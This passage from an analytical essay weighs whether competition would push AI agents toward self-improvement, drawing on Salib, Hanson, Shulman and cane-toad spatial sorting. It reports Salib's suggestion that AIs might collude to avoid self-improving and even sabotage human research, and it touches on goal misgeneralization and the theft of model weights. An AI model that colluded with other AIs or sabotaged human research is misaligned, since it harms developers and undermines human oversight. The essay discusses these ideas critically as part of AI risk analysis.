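| 10% | 0.01% |

A loss of 1 per cent would be a nuisance, but 10 per cent would be fatal. Competition might also continue after all the matter is in use, since machines wear out and agents can compete to replace them. The goal-keeper falls a thousandfold behind after about 10/*c* doublings, which is 1,000 doublings if *c* is 1 per cent and ten trillion if *c* is one part in a trillion, like Shulman's penalty for probes.

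Most of the work may also come during redesigns, in which case it ends when they do. Suppose an agent makes 20 major redesigns and spends an extra month on each to check that its goal has survived. It finishes at most 20 months behind its rival. If both then grow by 10 per cent a month, the rival is at most 6.7 times larger, and that ratio stops growing. The essay's argument is much stronger if useful redesigns never run out, because then the delays keep adding up.

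Only the difference between the two agents' burdens matters, and the self-improver also has some interpreting to do. It has to decide what counts as capability, and whether a successor with a completely new design is still itself. But rivals would punish a self-improver that got capability badly wrong, whereas nothing in the competition corrects an agent that is wrong about what counts as a paperclip. I expect the essay is right about the direction of the effect.

 

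The size is much less certain, and it could fall anywhere in the table.

### Why an AI might refuse to improve itself

The law professor Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that the difficulty of keeping a goal could stop self-improvement altogether. People have reason to fear an AI more capable than themselves, because its goals may differ from theirs. An AI considering whether to build a better AI has the same reason to fear the result.

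Salib gives the example of an AI that learned to make paperclips by bending metal and now cares about bending. It trains a more capable successor using the same reward it was trained on. The successor discovers that casting paperclips in moulds is more efficient and comes to care about casting. The successor makes more paperclips, but the first AI wanted metal bent, so the two now compete for the same metal.

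Using the same reward doesn't prevent this, because AI systems often learn to pursue something that was only correlated with the reward in training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so every key was useful. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

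Whether an AI refuses to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities. Salib expects it to first recognise the danger of self-improvement, then become able to improve itself, and only later learn how to give a successor its own goals. An AI with only the first two abilities could improve itself but would choose not to. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way".

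This prediction is hard to test while people decide whether to build the next model, because the pace of progress is then weak evidence of what an AI would choose for itself.

One objection is that some improvements don't change an AI's goals. An AI could buy faster chips, or find a quicker way to do a calculation that gives the same answer. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively safe, but suggests that a mind running much faster might come to want different things. Salib also warns that copies can be rivals. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, each copy will want to do the bending and will compete with the original. These are fair warnings about large changes, but they give an AI little reason to refuse a chip that is 10 per cent faster.

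Competition is a bigger problem for Salib's argument. Suppose a careful AI needs two years to ensure that a successor shares its goals, while an AI that doesn't care about its successors' goals builds one every six months. The careless AI will have had four successors by the time the careful one has its first. Salib answers that AIs might agree not to improve themselves, since they may be able to inspect one another's code and there may be few of them at first, and that they might even sabotage human research. But such an agreement would have to include every AI capable of improving itself, and people could keep building new ones.

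Even if the careless AI wins, the result isn't quite what the strong claim predicts, because an AI that is indifferent to its successors' goals doesn't reliably pass on any goal, including a desire for self-improvement. Carelessness can also backfire, because a designed successor may be worse than its designer, as in Harris's model. Even a careless AI has to test whether a successor works, and many of those tests would also show whether the successor still does the same job, so not caring may save little time.

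### A single dominant agent

Competition can't remove the goal of an agent that has already defeated all its rivals, but the April essay gives reasons to doubt that a crude goal would last even then. Real neural networks are messy, and their goals may drift. The essay also argues that it's contradictory to imagine a mind that is reflective enough to conquer the world yet never notices that its goal is an accident of training.

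An agent can notice where a goal came from and keep it anyway. Salib points out that people learned from Darwin why they enjoy food and sex, and went on enjoying them. Few people would give up the goal of not starving to make their descendants 20 per cent more fertile.

Drift is a more serious possibility. A dominant agent would probably consist of many copies and subsystems, and if these competed for computing power, selection could start again among them. The agent could limit this by choosing which ones to copy, as developers do with their models. This would be breeder selection, and it would favour whatever served the agent's goal.

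The essay names several observations that would count against its view, besides repeated defeats of intelligence optimizers by agents with narrow targets:

- more capable models keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world;
- systems that modify themselves protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards keeping their options open;
- reflection doesn't generally unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AI systems;
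- a dominant agent locks in a simple goal before selection can act on it.

The experiment with keys and chests gives mixed evidence on the first of these. The AI didn't learn its literal training target, which fits the essay's view, and it turned a means into an end, much as Land says nature does. But that end was collecting keys, which is as narrow a goal as opening chests and has little to do with general intelligence.

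The essay's evidence about reflection comes from people, whose urge to explore the next valley grew into a wish to map the early universe. But most cosmologists want to know about the universe more than they want to become as capable as possible, so goals can widen without converging on capability.

### Racing for open space

A patient agent needs to have resources left when it stops competing, but the winners of a race for unclaimed territory might be those that use up everything on the way.

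Hanson (1998) modelled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In his model, colonists land at a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars, which belong to whoever arrives first. If colonies differ in their behaviour and the race goes on long enough, the leading edge will consist of colonies that advance at the highest speed they can sustain.

The colonists who hold the frontier needn't be the ones that multiply fastest. Suppose stars are 10 light-years apart. Slow colonists spend 100 years at each star and then fly at half the speed of light, so each step takes 120 years, and 20 seeds from each colony survive. Fast colonists leave after 30 years and burn everything they have to fly at 80 per cent of the speed of light, so each step takes 42.5 years, but only one seed from each colony survives. After 10,000 years the fast colonists have advanced about 2,350 light-years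 and the slow ones about 830, so the fast colonists hold the frontier.

If frontier colonies each left more than one successor, some could trade the extra successors for more speed and pull ahead. Hanson concludes that at a stable frontier, on average only one of the seeds from each star survives to found a colony.

Shulman's Locusts are suited to this race because they have no other use for the resources they burn. They would destroy a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent sooner, whereas a paperclip maximizer would rather keep the metal for paperclips. Two agents that both want to use the galaxy can agree to slow down because both would gain, but Locusts would gain nothing from such an agreement. Strategy stealing therefore fails if waste brings a large enough advantage in speed.

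If the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and one is 1 per cent faster, it is 10 light-years further out after travelling 1,000 light-years, and can begin to surround the other. With Shulman's penalty of one part in a trillion, it would have to travel 10 trillion light-years to gain the same lead. The expansion of the universe puts everything beyond a few billion light-years out of reach, so such a small difference never has time to matter. Shulman adds that the Eudaimonians would burn resources early on too, as long as this increased the total they could eventually use. They would stop as the reachable universe filled up, and would have no reason to burn the resources of the last places they settled.

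*Space races* questions how strong selection would be. Hanson's colonists take short steps, so there are many generations for selection to act on. If probes travel very long distances in one go, there are few generations, and the first settlers' choices may matter more. In a later essay, *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson makes the outcome depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

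Even if the Locusts win, the strong claim doesn't follow, because they want to spread and would improve themselves only when that made them faster. Hanson's model doesn't show how much research they would do, because it assumes technology has stopped changing. It does imply that colonists would wait indefinitely for an investment whose returns kept pace with the frontier, and Hanson suggests this might apply to research. A commenter on Shulman's post expected those who fell behind to do the research and beam the results forward by laser. Those at the frontier would then be fast copiers rather than researchers.

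### Cane toads at the invasion front

Biologists have watched a race of this kind in Australia, where people released cane toads in 1935. According to *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, the toads spread by 1 to 15 kilometres a year in the first decades and later by 55 to 60. Toads at the front move an average of more than 200 metres a night, while those in long-settled areas move less than 10. The difference is at least partly inherited, because offspring raised under the same laboratory conditions also differ in how fast they disperse. *The accelerating anuran* reports similar lasting differences in how toads hop.

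*Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads* describes the likely cause, which biologists call spatial sorting. The fastest toads in each generation reach the front together and breed with one another, so their offspring tend to be faster still. This can happen even if fast toads have no more offspring than slow ones, as with Hanson's colonists.

Speed seems to have harmed the toads' health, although biologists disagreed about the evidence. Early studies found a lot of spinal arthritis at the invasion front, especially in large toads with long legs. *Spinal arthritis in cane toads across the Australian landscape*, a 2018 study of more than 2,400 toads, linked the disease to tropical climates instead. The two groups then analysed the data together in *Spinal arthritis in invasive cane toads is linked to rate of dispersal* (Brown, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) and found that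 both had been partly right. Arthritis was more common in populations founded by fast-moving toads, in the tropics, and in larger toads. These correlations don't prove that speed causes the disease, but it is a plausible cause because movement stresses the spine.

The toads' speed also declines after the front has passed. Where the land is already full of toads, a toad gains little by rushing on, and one with a healthy spine may do better. A frontier can therefore favor a harmful trait without making it common everywhere. Similarly, an AI company that rushes carelessly into a new market could win most of the early customers and then lose them to a better product.

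### Whether settlers can defend what they hold

Slower types can come back only if whoever first took the land behind the front loses it. For patient agents in space, the bigger worry is losing what they have taken themselves. If attack is easier than defence, they may have to put all their resources into weapons for as long as any Locusts remain.

Distance favours the defender, because an attacker has to send its forces across light-years while the defender can use the local resources of a whole star system. Suppose stopping an attack takes a tenth of the resources used in the attack. An agent that spends 5 per cent of its resources on defence is then safe from any equally large rival that spends less than half of its own on attacking. The Locusts could still reach empty stars first, but they couldn't take the stars that patient agents had already reached.

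Shulman expects the size of interstellar space to help defenders, but concedes that the need for defence could rule out very slow plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy. Patient agents could still use their resources sooner. Defence would be harder if the most efficient structures were also large and fragile, or if an attacker could destroy a star system without occupying it.

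Distance gives AI systems on Earth very little protection. An attacker can reach a computer on another continent in a fraction of a second, and a single overlooked flaw may let the attacker steal a model's weights. If attackers keep finding new flaws, patient agents may have to keep improving their defences for as long as they have rivals. They would then look much like relentless self-improvers, though they would be improving to protect something else they value, such as paperclips.
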